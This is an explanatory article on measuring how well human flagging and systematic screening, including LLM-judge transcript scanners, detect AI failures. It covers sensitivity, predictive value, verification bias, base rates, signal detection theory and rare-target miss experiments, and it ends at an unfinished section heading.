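# Human flagging versus systematic screening for detecting AI failures

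## Flagging, screening and how their errors are counted

People learn about the failures of an AI system in two main ways. One is flagging, which hospitals and schools call referral: a person reports a problem they happened to notice, though nobody had a duty to look. For example, a user sees that a chatbot's answer is wrong and complains. The other is systematic screening, in which a fixed procedure covers every case, or a sample chosen without regard to how the answers looked. For example, a team checks every hundredth answer against a written standard, whether or not anybody has objected to it. A failure is an output or action that breaks the standard by which people judge the system. Depending on the standard, it may be a false statement, a refusal of a legitimate request, or a command that deletes the wrong file.

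Flagging and screening find different failures, and they also differ in what can be learned about their own errors. Anyone can check later whether a complaint was justified. But an answer that drew no complaint may have been right, wrong but unnoticed, or never read, and the complaints file looks the same in each case.

### Who judges, and which cases get a look

Comparisons of "human review" with "automated detection" tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether a person or software judges the cases. The second is whether the judge sees all the cases or only those that somebody noticed. Either kind of judge can be used with either kind of coverage.

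| | Only cases that somebody noticed | Every case, or a sample taken by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A person judges** | A user reads a wrong answer and complains | A team reads every hundredth answer |
| **Software judges** | A language model reads each complaint and decides whether the user was right | A language model reads every conversation and marks the failures |

Exhaustive human review is a form of screening. Someone who must read all 400 records in a batch is screening, even if she gets tired and misses many failures. A study that gives the same records to human readers and a language model therefore compares two judges while holding coverage fixed. A study that compares user complaints with a language model's scan of every conversation changes both the judge and the coverage, so if the scan finds more failures, the reason could be better judgment or wider coverage.

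Software that judges only what others have picked out is less familiar, but companies do use it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup at the Chinese company Tencent. A static analysis tool (a program that looks for bugs in code without running it) scans the code and raises alarms, and developers then inspect each alarm by hand. Du and colleagues tried using language models for the inspection. The scan is a form of screening, but the inspection covers only the alarms it raises, so even a careful inspector, whether a developer or a model, can't recover a bug that the scan missed.

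Checking an AI system for failures often means inspecting a transcript, the full record of a conversation or of an agent's run. An agent is a system that works towards a goal in a loop, deciding its own next step and using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Its transcript includes those tool calls. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated method of detecting patterns in such records. A scanner can be a simple keyword search. One of the paper's examples looks for refusals by searching the model's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". A scanner can also be an LLM judge, a language model with written instructions to read the transcript and mark failures. The paper's LLM judge for refusals gives each run one of four grades, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. *Invisible failures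 in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses an LLM judge to tag every conversation in a large sample, which puts it in the bottom right of the table.

An LLM judge's label is an opinion that depends on what the judge reads. *Transect* (2026), a paper on a tool for examining long agent runs, calls the labels of its own LLM judges "fallible model judgements". By default, its judge classifies the work of a sub-agent (a helper to which the main agent hands part of a task) from the instructions the sub-agent received. If the instructions ask for a literature survey and the sub-agent spends its whole run debugging, the judge still labels the work as a literature survey.

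Nobody can read every transcript in a large collection, so Dubois and colleagues advise sampling, either at random or by a strategy such as selecting runs that finished suspiciously quickly or oversampling a rare but serious category like mental health crises. Strategic sampling still counts as screening because it follows a fixed rule. But the share of failures in a strategic sample must be reweighted to estimate the share in the whole collection.

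### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are failures and 900 are sound. A detector flags 125 of the answers. Its errors are counted the same way whether it is a person, a scanner or an entire complaints process.

| | Failure | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) | 125 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (misses) | 855 (correct rejections) | 875 |
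| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The names in brackets are the terms that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, uses for the four outcomes of a forecast. In medicine, they are called true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Every measure below divides one cell or total by a total, and most of the confusion in the field comes from people losing track of which total to divide by.

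| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | failures as a share of all cases | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | hits as a share of all failures | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | misses as a share of all failures | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Specificity | correct rejections as a share of all sound cases | 855 / 900 = 95% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms as a share of all sound cases | 45 / 900 = 5% |
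| Positive predictive value | hits as a share of all flags | 80 / 125 = 64% |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 80 hits, and readers often confuse them. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, traces the mistake to what logicians call confusion of the inverse. For example, most dogs have four legs, but that doesn't mean most four-legged animals are dogs. Likewise, this detector catches 80% of failures, but only 64% of the cases it flags are failures.

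The table omits overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because it can make a detector look better than it is. Accuracy here is 93.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. The standard cautionary example is Finley's 1884 forecasts of tornadoes in the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% correct.

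These figures vary with how strict the detector is. A reviewer's response criterion is the amount of evidence they require before flagging. A reviewer who requires less will catch more failures but also flag more sound answers. Software can also be made stricter or more lenient. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) combines pairs of scanner runs in two ways. One counts a flag from either run as a violation, which favours sensitivity. The other gives more weight to agreement between the runs, which reduces false alarms.

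The reported prevalence of failures also depends on the unit of counting. An agent's run may contain 200 messages, one of which includes a disastrous tool call. That is one failure in one case if a study counts transcripts, but one in 200 if it counts messages. Two studies of the same system can therefore report very different prevalences even if they agree on everything that happened.

Differences in coverage can also make comparisons between flagging and screening misleading. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers, 10,000 of them failures, and a team reads every hundredth answer and catches 80% of the failures it reads. The team reads 1,000 answers, including about 100 failures, and catches about 80. Its sensitivity is 80% on the sample and 0.8% on the system's whole output, and both figures are correct. If users complain about only 3% of all failures, they flag 300, nearly four times as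 many as the team catches, but the team is still far better placed to estimate the total number of failures. For complaints, only sensitivity on the whole output makes sense, and it depends on whether anyone read the answer, saw the problem and chose to report it.

### The reference standard and verification bias

To fill in the two-by-two table, somebody has to know which answers really were failures. The reference standard is the more thorough check that a study treats as the truth. Medical writers used to call it the "gold standard", but Trevethan notes that they have increasingly dropped the phrase because it endorses a check that may itself be faulty. Some properties of AI output are easy to check. For example, a short program can tell whether a reply is valid JSON, a common data format. For harmfulness or tone, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters, who will often disagree,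 and who ideally see neither the scanner's verdict nor what the researcher hopes to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* takes human grades as correct and measures its scanners against them. This is reasonable, but when a scanner is right and the human grader is wrong, the error is counted as the scanner's.

Thorough checks take a lot of work, so people tend to reserve them for cases that already look bad. Verification bias is the error that arises when only flagged cases receive the thorough check. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose that experts examine only the 125 flagged ones, confirming 80 failures and dismissing 45 flags. Every failure they know of was flagged, so they calculate sensitivity as 80 out of 80, or 100%. Its true value is 80%, because another 20 failures are among the 875 answers that nobody checked. Specificity is underestimated,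 at 0%, because every answer known to be sound was also flagged. The positive predictive value is still correct at 64%, because it depends only on the flagged answers.

A company that investigates only complaints can calculate what share of them it upheld, but not what share of failures its users report.

Real data usually include checks on a few unflagged cases too, which makes the bias harder to see. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented cancer screening programme in which 500 people have a scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. Among only the people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 out of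 60, or 58%.

The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 abnormal scans meant disease, then about 67 of all 100 did. If 5 of 40 normal scans hid disease, then about 50 of all 400 did. Corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and corrected specificity is 91%. The scan looked sensitive and not very specific, and it was the other way round. (All this assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also sent people whose symptoms worried them, the simple scaling fails.)

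The correction is also fragile. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cases of disease, corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With 1 case it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. A single patient among 500 changes the estimate by ten points or more. Anyone who estimates how many AI failures were missed by checking a handful of unflagged transcripts has the same problem, and the remedy is to check more of them. Dubois and colleagues say that when a scanner reports only detections, a sample of its non-detections needs to be reviewed too.

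Human judgement is as exposed to this problem as a scan or a scanner. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines research on whether police officers can tell that someone has taken drugs. In two of the three studies, only people who failed the officer's evaluation took a toxicology test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists several names for the problem, including referral bias, ascertainment bias and work-up bias. It also describes a variant in which unflagged cases are checked by a different method. This would happen if experts read the flagged transcripts and a cheap model read the rest. The estimates can then be too high or too low.

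### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

The hypothetical detector raised 45 false alarms, which is 5% of the 900 sound answers and 36% of the 125 flags. Published work may use "false positive rate" for either percentage.

*Deepfake*, a review of terms and measures for the detection of faked media, defines the false positive rate as a share of the sound cases and gives "false alarm rate" as a synonym. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* gave a good argument for this definition in 1974, which is that errors should be counted against the cases that could have produced them. A healthy woman can get a false positive but never a false negative, so the number of false positives should be divided by the number of healthy women.

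Du and colleagues use the term in the second way. Their dataset has 433 alarms, 328 of them wrong, and they give the share of false alarms as over 76%. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) also uses it for the share of reported findings that turned out to be wrong. There is a practical reason for this usage. Both studies started from a set of flags, which doesn't show how much sound code the tool left unflagged. Researchers who check only flags can calculate only the second of the two quantities.

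Statisticians have also had trouble with the name. Colquhoun had called the share of statistically significant findings that are false the "false discovery rate", but in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015) he conceded that "false-positive rate" might have been the better term. By 2017, in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, he had settled on "false positive risk". Weather forecasters distinguish a false alarm *rate* (the first meaning) from a false alarm *ratio* (the second). Finley's 72 mistaken tornado forecasts give a rate of 2.6% and a ratio of 72%. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) found that 10 of 26 articles using these terms were inconsistent with the accepted definitions. The researchers who wrote it had mixed up the two terms in earlier work, and they recommend that everyone state how they calculated the figure.

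The choice of denominator matters more as failures become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers had been failures, the same detector would have flagged 16 of them along with 49 of the 980 sound answers. The share of sound answers flagged would still be 5%, but the share of flags that are wrong would rise from 36% to 75%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states the general rule that sensitivity and specificity are usually taken as stable for a given test, while predictive values change with prevalence. The rule holds as long as the detector stays the same, as a string search does, but a person may flag differently after reading 300 sound transcripts in a row.

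## How the failure rate changes what a flag means

In the example of 1,000 answers, the chance that a flagged answer was a real failure fell from 64% to 25% when failures became rarer, even though the detector worked as well as before. A short formula gives this chance for any failure rate.

### Bayes' rule for flags

Write p for prevalence, se for sensitivity and sp for specificity. A share p of all cases are failures, and the detector flags a share se of those, so real flags make up se × p of all cases. The remaining 1 − p are sound, and the detector wrongly flags 1 − sp of them, so false flags make up (1 − sp) × (1 − p). The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore:

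PPV = se × p / (se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a failure into the probability of a failure given a flag. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and a screen with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity covers all of them. (These detector figures, like the others in this section that have no named source, are invented for illustration.)

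| Prevalence | Failures | Real flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

As prevalence falls from 5% to 0.1%, the number of false flags barely changes, because nearly all outputs are sound at either rate, but the number of real flags drops from 450 to 9. Reviewers have about 585 flags to read at 1% prevalence and about 509 at 0.1%, so making the system ten times more reliable saves them little reading.

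If people flag what they happen to notice, with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity, then at 1% prevalence they raise 40 real flags and 99 false ones. Their PPV is 29%, nearly twice the screen's, but they miss 60 of the 100 failures, while the screen misses 10. A manager who looks only at PPV would prefer human flagging. At 0.1% prevalence, its PPV falls to 4%, so it has the same problem as the screen, but at a lower failure rate.

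The rule is easier to use with odds. At 1% prevalence there is one failure for every 99 sound outputs. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, se / (1 − sp), which is 18 for the screen and 40 for the people. After a flag from the screen, the odds are 18 to 99, which is the 15% in the table. The screen's flags are more often right than wrong only when prevalence is above 1 in 19, or about 5%, and the people's flags only when it is above 1 in 41.

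Judged by the likelihood ratio, reducing the screen's false alarm rate is more worthwhile than raising its sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the ratio from 18 to 20, while halving the false alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% would double it to 36.

At 1% prevalence, the screen passes 9,415 outputs, of which 10 are failures, so 99.9% of the outputs it passes are sound. But 99% would be sound even if the screen flagged nothing, because only 1% of all outputs are failures.

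PPV depends heavily on prevalence, so a figure measured in one population can mislead in another. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its PPV is 82% where half the patients have the condition and 19% where 5% do. The guide warns against comparing tests by predictive values unless the populations are similar. Likewise, if a company tries its failure scanner on a test set in which half the cases are failures, the PPV it reports will be far higher than the one a customer with a 1% failure rate will get.

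### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The classic statement of this problem for automated alarms is Axelsson's (1999) *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when judging what a positive result means. He gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

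Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in its journal version in 2000, describes a hypothetical small installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records show signs of an attack. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real.

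Raising the false alarm rate lowers the PPV much more. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. If 1 event in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most 2 true alarms, so the PPV is about 2%.

One officer might have time to check 102 alarms. Axelsson thought that the officer would soon learn to ignore them instead. This is the weakest step in the argument, and he was open about it: nobody had run experiments on how people respond to intrusion alarms. He relied on research about operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which seemed to indicate that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. (Axelsson, too, uses "false alarm rate" in both senses, here for the share of alarms that are wrong.)

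He then set a target of 70% detection with false alarms on 1 event in 100,000, and compared it with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and some of those didn't reach 70% detection either. Systems that flagged anything unusual were furthest from the target. Some that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close, but he left open whether they would do as well in real use.

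The exact target depends on guesses, since Axelsson called his intrusion frequencies subjective and treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. It also depends on the unit, because a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day if the detector judges events and ten if it judges single records. But the general argument doesn't depend on his numbers. He expected faster computers to produce more log data without a matching rise in attacks, which would make attacks a smaller share of the records. Failures likewise become a smaller share of an AI system's traffic when the traffic grows faster than they do.

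He advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to find. Even a rate of 0.1% is high if it produces 100 false alarms when there are only 2 attacks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument two decades later and found that people in the field still didn't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

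### Checking the flags a second time

One remedy is to have people re-check the outputs the screen flags. At 1% prevalence, they receive 585 outputs, 90 of them failures. If the reviewers have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, they confirm 72 of the 90 failures and wrongly confirm about 50 of the 495 sound outputs, which raises PPV from 15% to 59%.

Without the screen, the same reviewers would read all 10,000 outputs and raise 80 correct flags and 990 false ones, for a PPV of 7%. When the screen runs first, they read about 6% of the outputs and most of their flags are correct, but the two stages together miss 28 failures, 10 that the screen passed and 18 that the reviewers dismissed.

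This calculation assumes independence, meaning that reviewers are as likely to clear a sound output that the screen wrongly flagged as any other sound output, and as likely to catch a failure that the screen flagged as one that it missed. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because a sound output that looks wrong to software may well look wrong to a person too. If the reviewers' specificity on those 495 outputs were 70% instead of 90%, they would wrongly confirm about 149 of them, and PPV would be 33%. The failures that the screen catches may also be the more blatant ones, in which case the reviewers would confirm more than 72 of them.

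The screen also raises the share of failures from 1% in the system's output as a whole to 15% in the reviewers' queue. Using the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings assumes that this share doesn't affect how people judge.

A team that worries more about misses could have people review the outputs that the screen *passed*. They would read 9,415 outputs, find 8 of the remaining 10 failures and raise about 940 false flags. Some medical screening trials similarly give a second test only to people whose first test was negative. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results* models this design, and in its base scenario the observed sensitivity of the second test was 12% too high. The observed specificity was also biased because the count included misclassified cases, and this bias grew as the disease became more common. A team that counts every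 output passed by both stages as sound would make a similar mistake.

### How strict a reviewer should be

So far each detector has had a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But people can choose how much evidence to require before flagging something, and the sensible amount depends on how common failures are. Signal detection theory is the standard way to work out that amount.

The theory treats a reviewer's impression of an output as a single number for how strong the evidence is that something is wrong. Failures get higher numbers on average, but the impressions are noisy, so some good outputs look suspicious and some failures look fine. The numbers for the two groups therefore form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags every output above a cutoff called the response criterion.

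Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the reviewer can tell failures from sound outputs, regardless of where the criterion is set. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the difference between discriminability and the criterion with two people taking a memory test for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and mistakes 16% of the new faces for old ones. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. Averaging each person's accuracy on old and new faces gives 84% for the first and 74% for the second, which suggests that the first has the better memory. But d′ is about 2 for both, and the second person is just more willing to say yes.

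The best criterion follows from comparing expected costs. Suppose a reviewer thinks that an output has probability q of being a failure. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm, and passing it has an expected cost of q × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the better choice when the odds, q / (1 − q), exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule those odds are p / (1 − p) times the likelihood ratio of the evidence, meaning how many times more often a failure gives that impression than a sound output does. Rearranging, the reviewer should flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

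β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Landy derives the same rule in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*. He defines each cost as the difference in value between the right and wrong responses to that kind of case, so it includes any reward for being right. The best criterion on the evidence scale is at d′/2 + ln β / d′, measured in standard deviations from the centre of the curve for sound outputs. The table applies this formula to a reviewer with d′ = 1.5.

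| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best miss rate | Best false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 76% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 99% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.18 | 3% | 65% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 38% | 11% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best miss rate rises from 23% to 76% as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. The stricter criterion behind this rise reduces total errors, so a higher miss rate needn't mean the reviewer is careless. In 1,000 outputs with 100 failures, a reviewer who kept the lenient criterion from the first row would make about 23 misses and 204 false alarms, or 227 errors. The stricter criterion gives about 76 misses and 12 false alarms, or 88 errors. Never flagging anything gives 100. The stricter criterion also raises PPV from 27% to 66%. A reviewer who adjusts can therefore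 avoid much of the fall in PPV that occurs with a fixed detector, but will miss more failures.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best policy at 1% prevalence is to flag almost nothing, which is a good reason to doubt that they are equally bad. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a false alarm leads to a bag search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss might let a bomb onto a plane. The rarity of bombs favours a strict criterion, but the harm from missing one favours a lenient one. In the table, making a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm exactly cancels the effect of 10% prevalence. If a miss is fifty times as bad at the same prevalence, the reviewer should flag 65% of sound outputs to miss only 3% of failures. Someone reviewing an AI system should use very different criteria for a clumsy sentence and a deleted database, even if they are equally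 rare.

Because the formula divides ln β by d′, reviewers who are worse at telling failures from sound outputs should adjust more for prevalence. At 10% prevalence, if misses and false alarms are equally bad and both reviewers use their best criterion, a reviewer with d′ = 3 misses 22% of failures and the reviewer with d′ = 1.5 misses 76%. Their false alarm rates are about the same. By raising d′, better tools or training can reduce misses without adding false alarms. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may only make them flag more readily.

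Real people may not behave like this. To use the formula, a reviewer must know the prevalence and how bad each kind of error is, and a user who happens to notice a bad answer usually knows none of this. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that people don't easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs, even in the laboratory. Ackermann and Landy (2014), in *Suboptimal Decision Criteria Are Predicted by Subjectively Weighted Probabilities and Rewards*, varied the probability of a target and the reward for finding it, and their observers also fell short of the best criterion. The formula is still useful as a yardstick. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, compares the animals' criteria with a "line of optimal response" that comes from the same equation.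 Experiments on reviewers have measured how far people shift their criterion when targets become rare.

Wixted points out that real data often don't fit the model's two bell curves of equal width, and in that case a single d′ is a poor summary. Nor can d′ be calculated for someone who catches every failure or none, which will happen often when failures are rare. A batch of 400 outputs at 1% prevalence contains only 4 failures. The usual correction subtracts half a failure from a perfect score, so a reviewer who catches all 4 gets a hit rate of 87.5%. The correction has a large effect on that figure because there are so few failures.

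### When rare failures are also harder to spot

A keyword search has no criterion to shift, but its sensitivity can still change if the failures change. Suppose an early version of a system produces 400 blatant failures and 100 subtle ones in 10,000 outputs, and a keyword search catches 95% of the blatant failures and 40% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 84%. The developers then fix most of the blatant failures, and the next version produces 20 blatant failures and 80 subtle ones. The same search now has a sensitivity of 51%. Anyone who still used 84% in Bayes' rule would expect the search to flag 84 of the 100 failures, when it would flag only 51.

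Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* acknowledges in a parenthesis that population factors can make sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale such as blood sugar. Tests measure that quantity with some error, so people close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result. In a population with lower blood sugar overall, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do tend to be only just over the cut-off, so the test misses more of them. Healthy people are further below the cut-off, so the test raises fewer false alarms. In the paper's simulation, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30% across the range of prevalence.

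A test's accuracy depends on how the cases are spread out as well as how many there are. Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a population made up of two well-separated groups. With 20% of people diseased, the test had 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In the population with a single continuous spread and the same prevalence, it had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

They give the hypothetical case of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares ear, nose and throat patients who have the infection with orthopaedic patients, and reports 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. At 10% prevalence, that implies a positive predictive value (PPV) of 78%. A study of the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which implies a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence. Both calculations use the right prevalence but different sensitivity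 and specificity, so correcting for prevalence alone isn't enough.

This matters for any team that develops a scanner on cases people have complained about. People are likely to complain about the more obvious failures, much as a hospital clinic sees the clearer cases of a disease. The scanner's sensitivity on those cases will probably be higher than its sensitivity on all output, which includes many failures that nobody noticed.

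The effect appears in only some tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. For AI failures, the direction could even reverse if a system's developers removed its subtle errors and left a few spectacular ones.

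As failures become rarer, there may be more misses and fewer false alarms, either because reviewers require more evidence before flagging or because the failures are subtler. It is usually impossible to tell these explanations apart from a working system's records, because the frequency and character of the failures change together. An experiment can separate them by drawing on the same pool of failures throughout and changing only how often they appear.

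## Experiments on reviewers looking for rare failures

The best-known experiment of this kind used imitation baggage X-rays. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects, shown as overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered, so the misses weren't caused by a time limit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), who ran their own version in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, report that people in the original experiment missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

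### Missing a target or pressing the wrong key

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after many pictures in a row without a tool, people give up sooner, often before they have searched for as long as it usually takes to find one. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that some misses happen because people who have answered "no" hundreds of times press the key again out of habit, then notice the tool a moment later. They had 20 people search for tools and gave half of them an extra key that reversed their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools that people missed.

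| | Tool in 50% of pictures | Tool in 10% | Tool in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections reversed a miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct themselves, but their data don't support a claim that strong. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and a comparison with only ten people per group could easily fail to confirm a rise of that size. Each person also saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, so a 10% miss rate is two tools. Still, the correction key clearly removed most of the effect.

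Someone who reviews hundreds of short AI outputs quickly should therefore be able to go back and correct a decision. This would probably help less with long transcripts. People in this experiment took under three seconds per picture on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty keypresses could explain misses by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

False alarms fell as tools became rarer, while misses rose. Without the correction key, people wrongly reported a tool in 0.70% of pictures without one when tools were common and 0.06% when they were rarest. The usual interpretation, described in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before answering "yes" and search for less time before answering "no".

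The rarity of each *kind* of target may matter as well as the rarity of targets overall. In a mobile game that imitates airport screening, players look for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rare items, so the gap probably reflects learning as well as expectation. An AI system that fails in 5% of its outputs may fail in fifty different ways, each occurring in 0.1% of outputs, and its reviewers would then be in much the same position as these players.

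The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, in an experiment similar to one of Wolfe's. The researchers thought their task might have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

### Radiologists at work

Students looking for hammers have little at stake. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether professionals behave the same way. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Fifty showed biopsy-confirmed cancers, and fifty came from women who had stayed healthy for at least two years. Each case had a fictitious name and history, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The extra cases raised the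 share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false positive rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

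The 30% is not a normal miss rate for mammography. Some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had passed as healthy a year or two before the diagnosis. Wolfe gave the same caution in WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011), explaining that the set leaned towards hard cases. The comparison between 30% and 12% is the important result, because both figures come from the same 50 cancers.

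It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from rarity, because the laboratory session also changed the consequences. Flagging a healthy woman's mammogram there didn't send anyone for further tests. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, and should therefore have missed fewer cancers at work. That answers an objection about effort, but a sensible reader would still flag more readily in the laboratory, where false alarms had no consequences for patients, even if cancer were equally common in both settings. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't run the ideal experiment. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory study with cancer in 1% of cases would need thousands of healthy mammograms.

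A stricter criterion may also not be the whole explanation. Suppose the laboratory readers, who had 12% misses and 27% false alarms, had simply demanded more evidence until they missed 30%. In the standard model with two equal bell curves, their false alarms would have fallen to about 10%. The figure at work was 20%, which suggests that the radiologists were also somewhat worse there at telling cancers from healthy tissue. But that 20% is only 10 mammograms out of 50, because each case had only one reader at work.

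An earlier laboratory study, reported by David Gur and colleagues in 2003, found that prevalence made no significant difference to how accurately readers detected disease in medical images. This seems to contradict the results above, but the study's measure of accuracy can stay the same while readers miss more disease. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose a reader facing rare disease lowers every score by 10 points out of 100. A diseased case that would have scored 55 now scores 45, and a healthy one that would have scored 40 now scores 30. That case still ranks higher, so the AUC stays the same, but a reader who flags everything above 50 now misses the diseased case.

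Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, re-analysed the confidence ratings from an earlier study with 14 readers. According to Evans and colleagues, the ratings changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in criterion. The studies are compatible because Gur measured how well readers rank cases and found no change, while Evans measured how many cancers readers miss when they must decide and found a large change. Rare failures are therefore less of a problem for someone who uses reviewers to rank AI outputs by suspicion than for someone who uses their yes-or-no verdicts.

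### When most reviewers miss the same failure

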